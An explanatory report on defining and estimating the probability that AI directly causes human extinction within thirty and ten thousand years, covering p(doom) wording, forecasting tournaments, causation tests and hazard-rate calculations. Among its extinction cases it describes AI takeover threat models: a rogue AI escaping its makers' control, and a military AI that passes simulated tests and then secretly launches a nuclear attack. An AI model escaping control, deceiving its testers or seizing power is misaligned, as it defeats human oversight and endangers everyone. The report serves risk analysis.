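# The probability that AI directly causes human extinction within thirty years and within ten thousand years

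## The two questions and the terms they use

Human extinction from artificial intelligence would mean that AI systems, or people using them, kill every human being. AI researchers, forecasters and philosophers have estimated its probability for years, and their estimates differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI (extinction, or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects that some people survive), while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI might kill everyone* guessed about 1 in 10 million for human extinction over the next ten years.

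Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI. Some of it comes from people answering different questions, and two questions in particular are easy to run together:

- **The thirty-year question:** How likely is it that AI directly causes human extinction within thirty years from now?
- **The ten-thousand-year question:** How likely is it that AI directly causes human extinction within ten thousand years from now?

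Extinction here means the death of every human being. "Directly" means that AI systems, or people using them, kill everyone by an identifiable act or course of action. A long decline that AI only contributes to does not count.

The same person can give very different answers to the two questions. Clara, an invented forecaster, gives 2% for the thirty-year question. She doubts that anyone will soon build a system able to kill eight billion people, she expects governments to react to the first serious accidents, and she thinks the last few thousand survivors of any attack would be very hard to reach. She gives 30% for the ten-thousand-year question because the period is more than three hundred times as long, and she has no idea what AI systems will be able to do in the year 5000 or who, if anyone, will control them.

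Clara also assigns probabilities to two outcomes that neither question covers. She gives another 35% to a slow extinction, in which AI takes over work, government and culture, and the human population dwindles to nothing over centuries without anyone killing it off. She gives 15% to a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

| Event | Clara's probability |
|---|---|
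| AI directly kills everyone within thirty years | 2% |
| AI directly kills everyone within ten thousand years | 30% |
| Humanity dies out within ten thousand years, at least partly because of AI | 65% |
| Humanity dies out or loses control of its future within ten thousand years, at least partly because of AI | 80% |

Her four estimates are consistent with each other. The figure rises from 2% to 30% because she allows more time, to 65% because she counts more causes, and to 80% because she counts more outcomes. The two questions differ only in the time allowed, but people who talk about the far future often also count more causes and outcomes.

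Published figures often differ in all three respects. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, as reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Seven months earlier, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk had given a median of 25% in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The attendees were estimating the chance of extinction *or* permanent disempowerment by 2100, and the wording of their question left the cause open, so the higher figure doesn't show that the typical attendee was more worried than Hubinger. One attendee put extinction alone below 10%.

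### What a probability means for something that can happen only once

Nobody can estimate the probability of human extinction the way an insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire, by counting houses and fires. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent. Nor can anyone run the century a thousand times and count how often humans go extinct.

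A probability in this field is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects an event, given their evidence. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this interpretation in the 1920s and 1930s and tied it to betting. If Clara gives an event a probability of 5%, she considers $5 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. She should be willing to buy the ticket for a little less or sell it for a little more.

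Betting also gives a way to test whether a person's probabilities are consistent. Suppose Clara had answered 5% to the thirty-year question and 3% to the ten-thousand-year question. She could have spotted the mistake without knowing anything about AI, because extinction within thirty years is also extinction within ten thousand, so the second number can't be smaller than the first. A bookmaker could sell her a thirty-year ticket for $5 and buy a ten-thousand-year ticket from her for $3, leaving her $2 down. If extinction comes in year 20, both tickets pay $100 and the payments cancel, so she has still lost $2. She loses the same amount if it never comes. If it comes in year 5000, only the ticket she sold pays, and she loses $102.

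Nobody would be left to collect on an extinction ticket. Over short periods, people can still bet if the person who expects extinction takes the money now and repays it with a premium if humanity survives past an agreed date. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept $100 today in exchange for a promise to repay up to about $111, because a 90% chance of paying $111 costs about $100 on average. This arrangement is no use over ten thousand years, which leaves the consistency test and mental comparisons, such as whether extinction seems more or less likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty.

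The consistency test is easy to pass, since a person can do so by answering 99% to both questions or zero to both. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has given numbers of his own, but he is quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* as saying that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess". Ezra Karger, an economist who studies such forecasts, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not yet know how to get good forecasts from people when the probabilities are low. A person who answers 1% may have no settled view on whether the answer should be 0.1%.

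For this reason, some analysts prefer not to use a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using two measures, belief and plausibility. Roughly, belief measures how far the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves it open. When there is almost no evidence either way, belief is near zero and plausibility is near one, and the wide gap between them shows how little is known. A single estimate of 50% could come from the same ignorance or from very good evidence that the odds are even. Most of the literature still uses ordinary probabilities.

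Many of those are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another event happens. To get the probability that both happen, one multiplies:

P(takeover and extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover)

In a discussion under the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a commenter named Buck put the chance that AI systems seize power in the next ten years at about 35%. He said he mostly agreed with an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the chance of human extinction at around 25% if such a takeover happens. Multiplying the two gives about 9%. This doesn't answer the thirty-year question, because Greenblatt's 25% covers the three hundred years after the takeover, so part of the 9% may fall long after the thirty years are up. The figure also leaves out takeovers that begin in year 11 or later, and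 any extinction that does not involve a takeover.

Leaving out the condition on an estimate misleads readers more than an arithmetic error does. Someone might think there is an 80% chance of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, but only a 10% chance that anyone builds it in the next thirty years. This route would then add 8 percentage points to their thirty-year estimate, whereas the 80% figure alone makes extinction sound almost certain.

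### Human-level AI, superintelligence, takeover and disempowerment

Such forecasts usually suppose that a certain kind of AI exists. Human-level AI is, loosely, a system that can do nearly all the work people do at least as well as they do. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The exact wording of the definition can move a forecast by years. The organisers of the 2026 survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not employers adopt it. The roles counted include those of barbers and builders. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier if the question had been about computer jobs only.

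Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. Much of the worry about extinction concerns superintelligence more than human-level AI, because a system only as capable as a person would find it as hard to kill everyone as a person would. A million copies of that system working together might find it easier. People disagree about how quickly human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, and the answer greatly affects how much can go wrong within thirty years.

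In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built them. This need not kill anyone. Disempowerment means that people are alive but have lost the ability to decide what happens to them. A takeover would cause disempowerment suddenly, but disempowerment could also happen gradually, if people handed over one function after another to machines and then could not take them back.

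Writers don't always distinguish clearly between "extinction" and "disempowerment". Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment, whereas the organisers of the 2026 survey listed the two as alternatives. Their respondents read "disempowerment" in different ways. One did not count a future in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. On that reading, a world with no living people might not count as disempowerment, though it might well count as extinction.

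"Existential catastrophe" is a still broader term. Nick Bostrom's standard definition includes both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and any permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A civilisation of healthy, contented people who can never leave the solar system might qualify. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* announced a survey of people working on long-term AI issues that included an even broader question. It asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety. That question has no end date and doesn't require anyone to die, so a high answer to it is compatible with almost any answer to the thirty-year question.

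### Why a p(doom) needs a date and a definition

In conversation, people reduce all of this to p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Clara could truthfully report a p(doom) of 2% or 80%, depending on which meaning she uses.

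In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) lists several things the term can mean: the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after AGI arrives, given that it does arrive, and the same for superintelligence. He says there are about ten more. In a footnote, he adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the probability that AI ever kills us. King's main complaint is that each version depends on different considerations. Someone who thinks language models will never become AGI has a reason to give a low ten-year figure, but that reason has no bearing on what would happen if AGI did arrive. Two people can argue about whether superintelligence would be hard to align (that is, to give goals that suit its makers) when their numbers differ only because one expects superintelligence in 2030 and the other in 2130.

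People who agree can also appear to disagree. A commenter under *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagined a conversation in which Alice gives a p(doom) of 90% and Bob gives one of about 5%. Alice is counting human disempowerment, while Bob is counting only the killing of everyone. Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it in exchange for having AI, but Alice concludes that he expects people to stay in charge.

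A reader can't convert an undated figure into a thirty-year one without knowing how the speaker spreads the risk over time, which the speaker left out. Similarly, a reader who has only a figure for all causes can't work out how much of the risk comes from AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran, superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on questions that were settled within months or a few years) put the probability of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 1%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) reports that they put the probability of extinction from AI by that date at 0.38%.

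If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from campaigners who think the danger is extreme, objects to the term "p(doom)" because a high value can mean either that the world cannot prevent the catastrophe or that it can but won't. If listeners assume the first when most speakers mean the second, they may give up on something preventable. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, refuses to give a number because he has little confidence in his answer and thinks that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are.

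King advises saying exactly which future events the number covers, at least when talking to people who are comfortable with probabilities. This can take very few words. Axios gives Hinton's estimate that AI causes human extinction as 10% to 20%, with no date, so it could apply to either question. The commentator Andrew Doyle gives the same range with the words "within the next thirty years", which makes it very nearly an answer to the first question.

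## What counts as extinction directly caused by AI

A forecast with a date can still leave open how many people have to die and what AI has to do. Suppose a graduate student makes a virus with advice from a chatbot, and the virus kills everyone except 3,000 people in the Amazon. Some of the definitions that forecasters use would count this as human extinction caused by AI, while others would count it as neither extinction nor caused by AI.

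### How many people can survive an "extinction"

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022. Forecasters estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute. The estimates therefore cover outcomes in which up to 4,999 people survive, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* warns readers that "extinction" did not mean literal extinction.

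The population can't reach zero without first falling below 5,000, so the tournament's question should get at least as high a probability as literal extinction from the same cause by the same date. Any difference comes from futures in which a few thousand people survive and their descendants repopulate the world, or in which the survivors die out after that date. For example, a plague in 2098 could leave 3,000 people, the last of whom dies in 2130.

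Many of the forecasters seem to have thought that reducing humanity to 5,000 people would be almost as hard as killing everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Another thought an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. If they were right, the tournament's figures are a fair substitute for forecasts of literal extinction, at least with regard to the number of survivors.

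Looser thresholds include events that many people would survive. Hadshar lists the tournament's extinction figures alongside one from the forecasting website Metaculus for a fall in population of more than 95%, which could leave 400 million people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites definitions of a "global catastrophe" that start lower still, one at 10 million deaths and another at 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million. The tournament also asked about catastrophes, which it defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's armies each killed about 20% of humanity, according to Astral Codex Ten, but both took decades and might not have qualified. Superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 2.13%, more than five times their figure for AI-caused extinction.

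*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, replaced extinction with existential catastrophe as the main question. Existential catastrophe included both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. A world that stayed at 900,000 people for a million years would qualify, and so would a much more populous world that stayed extremely poor for that long.

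In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of every human in the universe, caused by an AI takeover and occurring within 300 years of it. If AI systems rewired everyone's brain to adore the AIs, he would count those people as dead, because the change would have turned them into entirely different people without their informed consent. If AI systems copied people's minds into computers, he would count the originals as dead only if they would object on reflection. He doesn't count it as extinction if people who could have carried on make an informed decision to die out or to turn themselves into something no longer human.

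So he could count humanity as extinct while eight billion human bodies were still alive, and could decline to count it as extinct when there were none. I doubt either case contributes much to his estimate, and he calls the brain-rewiring case unlikely, but a survey that counted bodies would classify both cases the opposite way.

Greenblatt's definition of takeover matters more, because it excludes AI systems that any group of people still controls. His 25% therefore doesn't cover a dictator who causes human extinction by using obedient AI to kill everyone, eventually including himself.

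### Three tests for "caused by AI"

The verb "cause" in the tournament's question could mean several things. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same institute, asked more specifically whether the population would fall below 5,000 before 2100 "with AI being a proximate cause". The table compares the four definitions.

| Source | Who may still be alive | What AI must do | Time limit |
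|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar (the tournament) | Up to 4,999 people | "Cause" it | 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Up to 4,999 people | Be "a proximate cause" | 2100 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Fewer than a million people, or more in a very poor world, for a million years | Cause it | Must begin before 2100 |
| Redwood Research | Nobody, apart from people who chose to become something else | Seize power, with the deaths as a result | 300 years after the takeover |

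Lawyers have argued about causes for much longer than AI researchers have, and the candidate tests for AI resemble theirs.

The strictest definition, the agent test, requires that an AI system itself carry out the actions that kill everyone, without a person having chosen that result. When Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed their participants about the distant future, they listed extinction that AI causes intentionally, extinction that it causes unintentionally, and extinction through misuse. The first two pass the agent test, but misuse fails it because a person does the killing.

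Under the but-for test, an extinction counts if everyone would still be alive without AI. This covers most cases that pass the agent test, plus any misuse in which the human killer could not have succeeded without AI. Courts use a version of this test every day, and it works tolerably well for car accidents, but it is hard to apply over ten thousand years.

One difficulty with testing whether extinction would have happened without AI is that almost everything that happens in the year 7000 will depend on the invention of AI, just as almost everything that happens now depends on the invention of farming. Without farming there would have been no cities, no physicists and no hydrogen bomb, but nobody would say that farming directly caused a nuclear war. The test can also exclude cases it should include. Suppose a rogue AI kills everyone in 2090, but without AI a nuclear war would have killed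 everyone in the year 6000. Humanity would have died out within ten thousand years either way, so the test implies that AI didn't cause the extinction, which is absurd. The obvious repair is to ask whether those people would have died when and how they did without AI, but then the answer depends on how finely one describes the event.

The contributor test is the loosest. AI passes if it made extinction more likely, brought it forward or made it harder to stop. If a recommendation algorithm made the voters of two countries slightly more hostile to each other ten years before the countries fought a war that killed everyone, AI would count as a contributor. AI would probably pass this test for almost any extinction in the next few centuries. A large asteroid might be an exception, but AI could count as a contributor even then if astronomers had relied on a faulty AI system to look for it.

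Lawyers use the term "proximate cause" to limit how far back they trace such causal chains. Roughly, a cause is proximate if the harm follows from it without too many independent decisions or accidents in between. The word "directly" in the thirty-year and ten-thousand-year questions sets a similar limit by requiring an identifiable act or course of action. This requirement is wider than the agent test because it includes misuse. In most respects it is narrower than the but-for test, because it excludes any extinction in which nobody kills anybody. The AI must also have made a real difference to the killing, which is a matter of judgement. For example, an attack would not count if the terrorist had used AI only to proofread his writing.

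### Six ways the human species could end

The tests give the same result for some extinctions but not for others. Each of the following six cases ends with no biological humans left.

**A rogue AI releases a pathogen.** An AI system that has escaped its makers' control releases a disease that kills everyone. AI caused this extinction under all three tests. The case is harder to classify only if some people survive the disease, such as forty people at a polar research station who later die of old age. AI didn't kill those forty, but it left humanity with no future, so it seems reasonable to count the extinction as direct. The extinction would still be dated to the last death, so if the youngest survivor lives another sixty years, it would not count as extinction within thirty years.

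**A terrorist makes a pathogen with AI help.** This case fails the agent test, because the terrorist chose the goal and released the disease. Whether it passes the but-for test depends on what he could have done without AI. An expert who used AI to save a few weeks would probably have succeeded anyway, but someone with no training might have failed. Both questions count the extinction if the AI's help mattered.

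**AI-guided weapons escalate a nuclear war.** Politicians, officers and machines may all play a part in a nuclear war, so whether AI directly caused the extinction depends on what each of them did. If automated systems on both sides fire before anyone can intervene, the case passes the agent test. If a president orders a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles, the case fails the agent test but passes the but-for test. If AI only helped with supply routes in a war that would have killed everyone anyway, it was a contributor and did not directly cause the extinction. Hadshar quotes a tournament team's scenario in which a military trains a computer virus to start a nuclear war. The virus passes its simulated test and then, without its makers' knowledge, launches a real attack on 1 May, under cover of the Labour Day parades. In this scenario, the AI decides to use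 a weapon that the military supplied.

**Industrial expansion by AIs destroys the biosphere.** In these scenarios, human extinction is a side effect. After a takeover, AI systems build so many factories and power plants that the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Greenblatt mentions boiling the oceans and taking the biosphere apart for energy and materials. The tournament's forecasters came up with smaller versions, such as an AI that removes oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, or one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold.

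Both questions count extinction that AI systems cause by accident. If AI systems carry out an industrial expansion that kills everyone, the expansion passes the agent test because it is a course of action they took, just as a company that poisons a river has killed the fish whether or not it gave them any thought. Excluding accidental killing would leave out much of the risk that people worry about, since industrial expansion accounts for about 15 of the 25 percentage points in Greenblatt's estimate of extinction after a takeover.

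Extinction does not count as direct for either question if machines do all the work in an AI-run economy and people have fewer and fewer children over centuries, until they have none. Nobody is killed in this scenario. AI at least contributes to the extinction, but it may not be a necessary condition, since birth rates were falling in many countries long before people used chatbots.

**People choose to become digital minds.** AI makes it possible to copy a mind into a computer, and over several generations everyone accepts the offer. This would probably not have happened without AI, so the case passes the but-for test. Philosophers would disagree about whether the people survived in another form or died and left convincing copies. Under his rule about consent, Greenblatt would not call it extinction. Under the tournament's wording, the answer depends on whether a digital mind belongs to "the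 global population". For the two questions in this report, the case does not count as direct extinction, because neither AI nor anyone using it has killed these people.

| Case | AI is the agent | Not without AI | AI contributes | Counts as direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI releases a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorist makes one with AI help | No | Depends on his skills | Yes | Yes, if the help mattered |
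| AI-guided weapons escalate a nuclear war | Depends on who decides to fire | Depends on whether war was coming anyway | Yes | Yes, if AI's part was decisive |
| Industrial expansion destroys the biosphere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Births fall for centuries | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| People become digital minds | No | Probably | Yes | No |

The decline in births is the clearest example of a cause that could matter over ten thousand years but not over thirty. Even if no child were born after today, the youngest people would be only thirty in 2056. A more realistic decline would take far longer. If each generation were half the size of the previous one, a population of eight billion would take about 21 generations, or some six hundred years, to fall below 5,000. The voluntary move to digital minds could in principle happen faster, but everyone on Earth would have to adopt a technology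 that doesn't exist yet within thirty years.

A forecaster who mistakenly uses the contributor test will hardly change their thirty-year estimate because of these two cases, since neither is likely to finish in time, but their ten-thousand-year estimate could rise a great deal. The mistake is easy to make because people who worry about AI often describe the fast and slow routes together. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a researcher who works on gradual disempowerment writes that humanity could lose all power and go extinct, either quickly through a rogue AI or more gradually, and thinks this could be more likely than not. Only the rogue AI route counts towards the ten-thousand-year question, so that probability could be well below one half even if the researcher is right.

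Terrorism and nuclear war could both happen next year, so for them the choice of test also affects the thirty-year estimate. Someone who thinks AI will always follow instructions, and that somebody will eventually instruct it to do something terrible, would give a low probability under the agent test but might give a high one in answer to either of the two questions.

Extinction caused by AI's industrial expansion counts toward both probabilities, but it may add more to the ten-thousand-year one. It requires AI systems to take power, build industry on a planetary scale and have no sufficient reason to keep people alive. Whether this can happen within thirty years depends on how fast AI improves and how fast machines can build more machines.

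### Paul Christiano's estimates and a clock that starts with an event

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published separate personal estimates for several of these outcomes. They differed widely, though he may well have changed his mind since. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of "powerful AI" at 20%, with 11 points from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years at 46%.

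These figures overlap, which makes them confusing to read one after another. The 46% contains the whole 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and another 15% for futures that people ruin in some other way, for instance by setting up a permanent dictatorship. Pulled apart so that no outcome appears twice, his estimates come to roughly this:

| Outcome within ten years of powerful AI | Christiano's probability |
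|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most humans survive the ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% |
| No takeover and most humans survive, but the future is permanently damaged | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The table treats all of the takeover risk as falling within the ten years. Christiano didn't separate the risk within that period from later risk when he gave the figures, but he said afterwards that almost all of the takeover risk fell within it.

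None of the rows is a probability of human extinction. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, so as many as four billion people could still be alive. Extinction would also kill most humans, so his probability of extinction during those ten years can be no higher than his 20%, and it could be much lower. When he added up the 46%, he called the 9% for deaths without a takeover an "extinction probability", but he said he had been imprecise when a reader pressed him.

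The 9% also combines deaths that follow directly from building AI with deaths during the rapid change shortly afterwards. If AI speeds up science and a resulting weapon, otherwise unrelated to AI, kills everyone, Christiano wouldn't describe those people as having died "from AI". Their deaths would meet the but-for test but fall outside the two questions. He warned readers against taking any of the numbers too seriously, and said he might give 33% for something one day and 66% another.

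His ten years begin when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and nobody knows when that will be. The thirty-year question ends in October 2056. To convert a probability for his ten years into one for the thirty-year question, a forecaster needs a probability for each possible arrival date and has to work out how much of the decade after it falls before the deadline.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 20% is right and that the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, at two percentage points a year. If powerful AI arrives in October 2030, all 20 points fall before the deadline. If it arrives in October 2050, only six years' worth does, which is 12 points. If it arrives in 2060, none does. Someone who gives these three dates probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% would calculate:

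0.5 × 20% + 0.2 × 12% + 0.3 × 0% = 12.4%

That is still the probability that most humans die. If the same person thinks one in four of these disasters would kill everybody, their probability of extinction by October 2056 is about 3%. They would then have to subtract cases where AI didn't directly cause the deaths, and add the risk from AI systems that become dangerous before they can replace human workers.

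Some questions set a calendar deadline but also assume that AGI has arrived, so the time between the two can vary. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The 2100 deadline is seventy years after AGI if it arrives in 2030, but only about thirty if it arrives in 2069. The question also didn't specify AI as the cause, so extinction caused by an asteroid would count.

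The arrival date of powerful AI hardly matters for the ten-thousand-year question. Whether it arrives in 2030, 2130 or 3030, the following decade, which Christiano's 20% estimate covers, would fall entirely within the period. But that decade would be a very small part of the period, and his estimate excludes any deaths after it.

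## How risk adds up from thirty years to ten thousand

Christiano's decade leaves out more than 9,900 years of the longer period. To estimate the risk in those years, a forecaster needs a hazard rate, which is the chance of extinction in a given year if it has not already happened.

### A constant yearly risk

The simplest assumption is that the rate never changes. If the chance of extinction in any one year is h, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is 1 − h multiplied by itself T times. For small h this is almost exactly exp(−hT), where exp is the exponential function. The cumulative probability, which is the chance that extinction has happened by year T, is what remains:

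P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

Over short periods, the total risk is close to h times T, so a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 0.3% over thirty years. Over long periods, multiplying h by T overstates the risk, because it keeps adding risk in futures where everyone is already dead. At the same annual risk, it would give 100% after ten thousand years and 200% after twenty thousand, whereas the formula gives 63% after ten thousand.

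| Chance within 30 years | Yearly rate | Chance within 1,000 years | Chance within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 285 | 97% | Near certainty |
| 1% | 1 in 3,000 | 28% | 96.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 30,000 | 3.3% | 28% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 300,000 | 0.3% | 3.3% |

At the rate in the top row, humanity's chance of lasting ten thousand years is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The lower rows matter more in practice. Thirty-year estimates of 1% and 0.1% are less than one percentage point apart, and Karger's remark about low probabilities suggests that many people could not say which they believe. If the rate stays constant, the risk of extinction over ten thousand years is 96.5% under the first estimate and 28% under the second.

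Clara, the invented forecaster who gave 2% for thirty years and 30% for ten thousand, must expect the yearly risk to fall. At a constant rate, 2% over thirty years would become 99.9% over ten thousand. Her answers imply a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,500 until 2056 and an average of about 1 in 30,000 after that, which is a twentieth as high.

When the rate changes, h becomes a function of time, and the formula adds up the rate over the whole period:

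P(T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

It then matters a great deal how the rate falls. In each row below, the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 a year.

| What the rate does | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3.0% | Over 99.99% |
| Halves in 30 years, again in the next 60, again in the next 120, and so on | 2.1% | 16% |
| Halves every 30 years | 2.1% | 4.2% |

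Two people could agree about everything that will happen before 2056, both put the thirty-year risk at 2.1%, and still give ten-thousand-year estimates that differ by a factor of nearly four.

### Risks that come once and risks that continue

Nick Bostrom separates "state risks", which grow with the time spent in some condition, from "step risks", which come with making a particular change. Many writers call step risks "transition risks". Someone who lives beside a volcano runs a state risk. Having an operation is a transition risk, because a patient who survives it doesn't face the same odds again the next day.

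Humanity faces a state risk from asteroids for as long as everyone lives on one planet. The arrival of superintelligence looks more like a transition risk, which lasts only while the change is under way. Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that treating it as a state risk exaggerates the long-run danger, because the risk may not persist once people have survived the transition.

The two kinds of risk also call for different data. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected frequencies from past cases that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, and separated yearly risks from risks per event. For example, the chance that an asteroid strike causes extinction in a given year is a yearly risk, while the chance that a given strike causes extinction is a risk per event. The risk per invention doesn't measure the danger in each year after the invention, so multiplying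 it by the number of years doesn't give the risk over ten thousand years.

A forecast can include both kinds. Suppose the arrival of superintelligence carries a one-off 5% risk of extinction and leaves behind a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. To last ten thousand years, humanity has to survive the arrival and then every year that follows:

P = 1 − 0.95 × exp(−10,000/100,000) ≈ 14%

If superintelligence arrived tomorrow, the same assumptions would put the risk of extinction within thirty years at 5%. If it has only a 40% chance of arriving within thirty years, that risk drops to about 2%, but the ten-thousand-year risk stays near 14% as long as superintelligence arrives early in the ten thousand years.

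The assumption of a single transition is the argument's weak point. Rendall accepts that some risk might remain unless a benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all competitors, and Christiano put a separate 7% probability on a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds. If people or machines keep replacing AI systems with more capable ones, and each replacement carries a 5% risk, the total risk reaches 40% after ten replacements and 92% after fifty. Transitions recurring every few decades would therefore be, in practice, a state risk.

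### When nobody knows the rate

In the examples so far, the forecaster knows the yearly risk. Suppose instead that she thinks it is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, with equal probability, and that it stays the same every year. She should calculate the cumulative probability under each rate and average the two results.

| | Within 30 years | Within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| If the rate is 1 in 1,000 | 3.0% | Over 99.99% |
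| If the rate is 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| Equal credence in both | 1.5% | 50.5% |
| Extending the 1.5% at a constant rate | 1.5% | 99.3% |

The last row is based on an easy mistake, which is to treat a thirty-year figure that came from two very different possibilities as though it came from a single rate in between.

The forecaster's long-run figure is lower because survival is evidence against the dangerous rate. If humanity is still here after a thousand years, she should lower that rate's probability from 50% to about 27%, and after five thousand years to below 1%. Over those five thousand years, the risk she expects in the coming year would fall from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 130,000, even though neither of the two possible rates has changed.

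The *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, discounted the future by 0.1% a year to allow for the possibility of human extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years. Rendall finds the first figure plausible and the second much too low. He cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought Stern's rate was at least ten times too high. Somebody who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should average the chances of surviving ten thousand years at each rate, which gives about 18%. Averaging the rates first gives only 0.4%.

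Uncertainty can also raise a long-run estimate. Someone who is sure the risk is 1 in 1,000,000 a year will estimate a 1% risk over ten thousand years. If they allow a 10% chance that the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, their estimate rises to 11%.

Some of this uncertainty is about whether a danger exists at all. Superintelligence may be impossible to build, for example. Rendall quotes the economist Talbot Page's observation that with such a hypothesis "there is only one 'trial'", since it is either true or false and its chance of being true doesn't accumulate each year. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that superintelligence is impossible can't put the probability of extinction by superintelligence above 80%, however long the period.

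### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Humanity does have a long record of surviving natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to estimate an upper bound on the rate of extinction from all natural causes together. Their estimate covers dangers that nobody has discovered, which a sum of the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known dangers might leave out.

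They apply the constant-rate formula in reverse, using how long humanity has survived to limit the natural risk per year. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than 1 in 100 million, so a rate that high is very hard to believe. They calculated how much less likely each possible rate makes this survival than a negligible rate of 1 in 100 million a year would. Rates above 1 in 14,000 a year make it at least a million times less likely, and rates above 1 in 87,000 make it at least ten times less likely. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the ten-times threshold falls to 1 in 870,000.

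| Upper limit on the yearly natural risk | At most, within 30 years | At most, within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 (near certain) | 0.2% | About 50% |
| 1 in 87,000 (likely) | 0.03% | 11% |
| 1 in 870,000 (likely, counting all of *Homo*) | 0.003% | 1.1% |

These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true risk may be far below them. The most cautious version of the argument, in the top row, rules out only a natural extinction risk above 50% over ten thousand years. Ord's own estimate of the natural risk over the next century is 1 in 10,000, which would come to about 1% over ten thousand years if the risk per century stayed the same.

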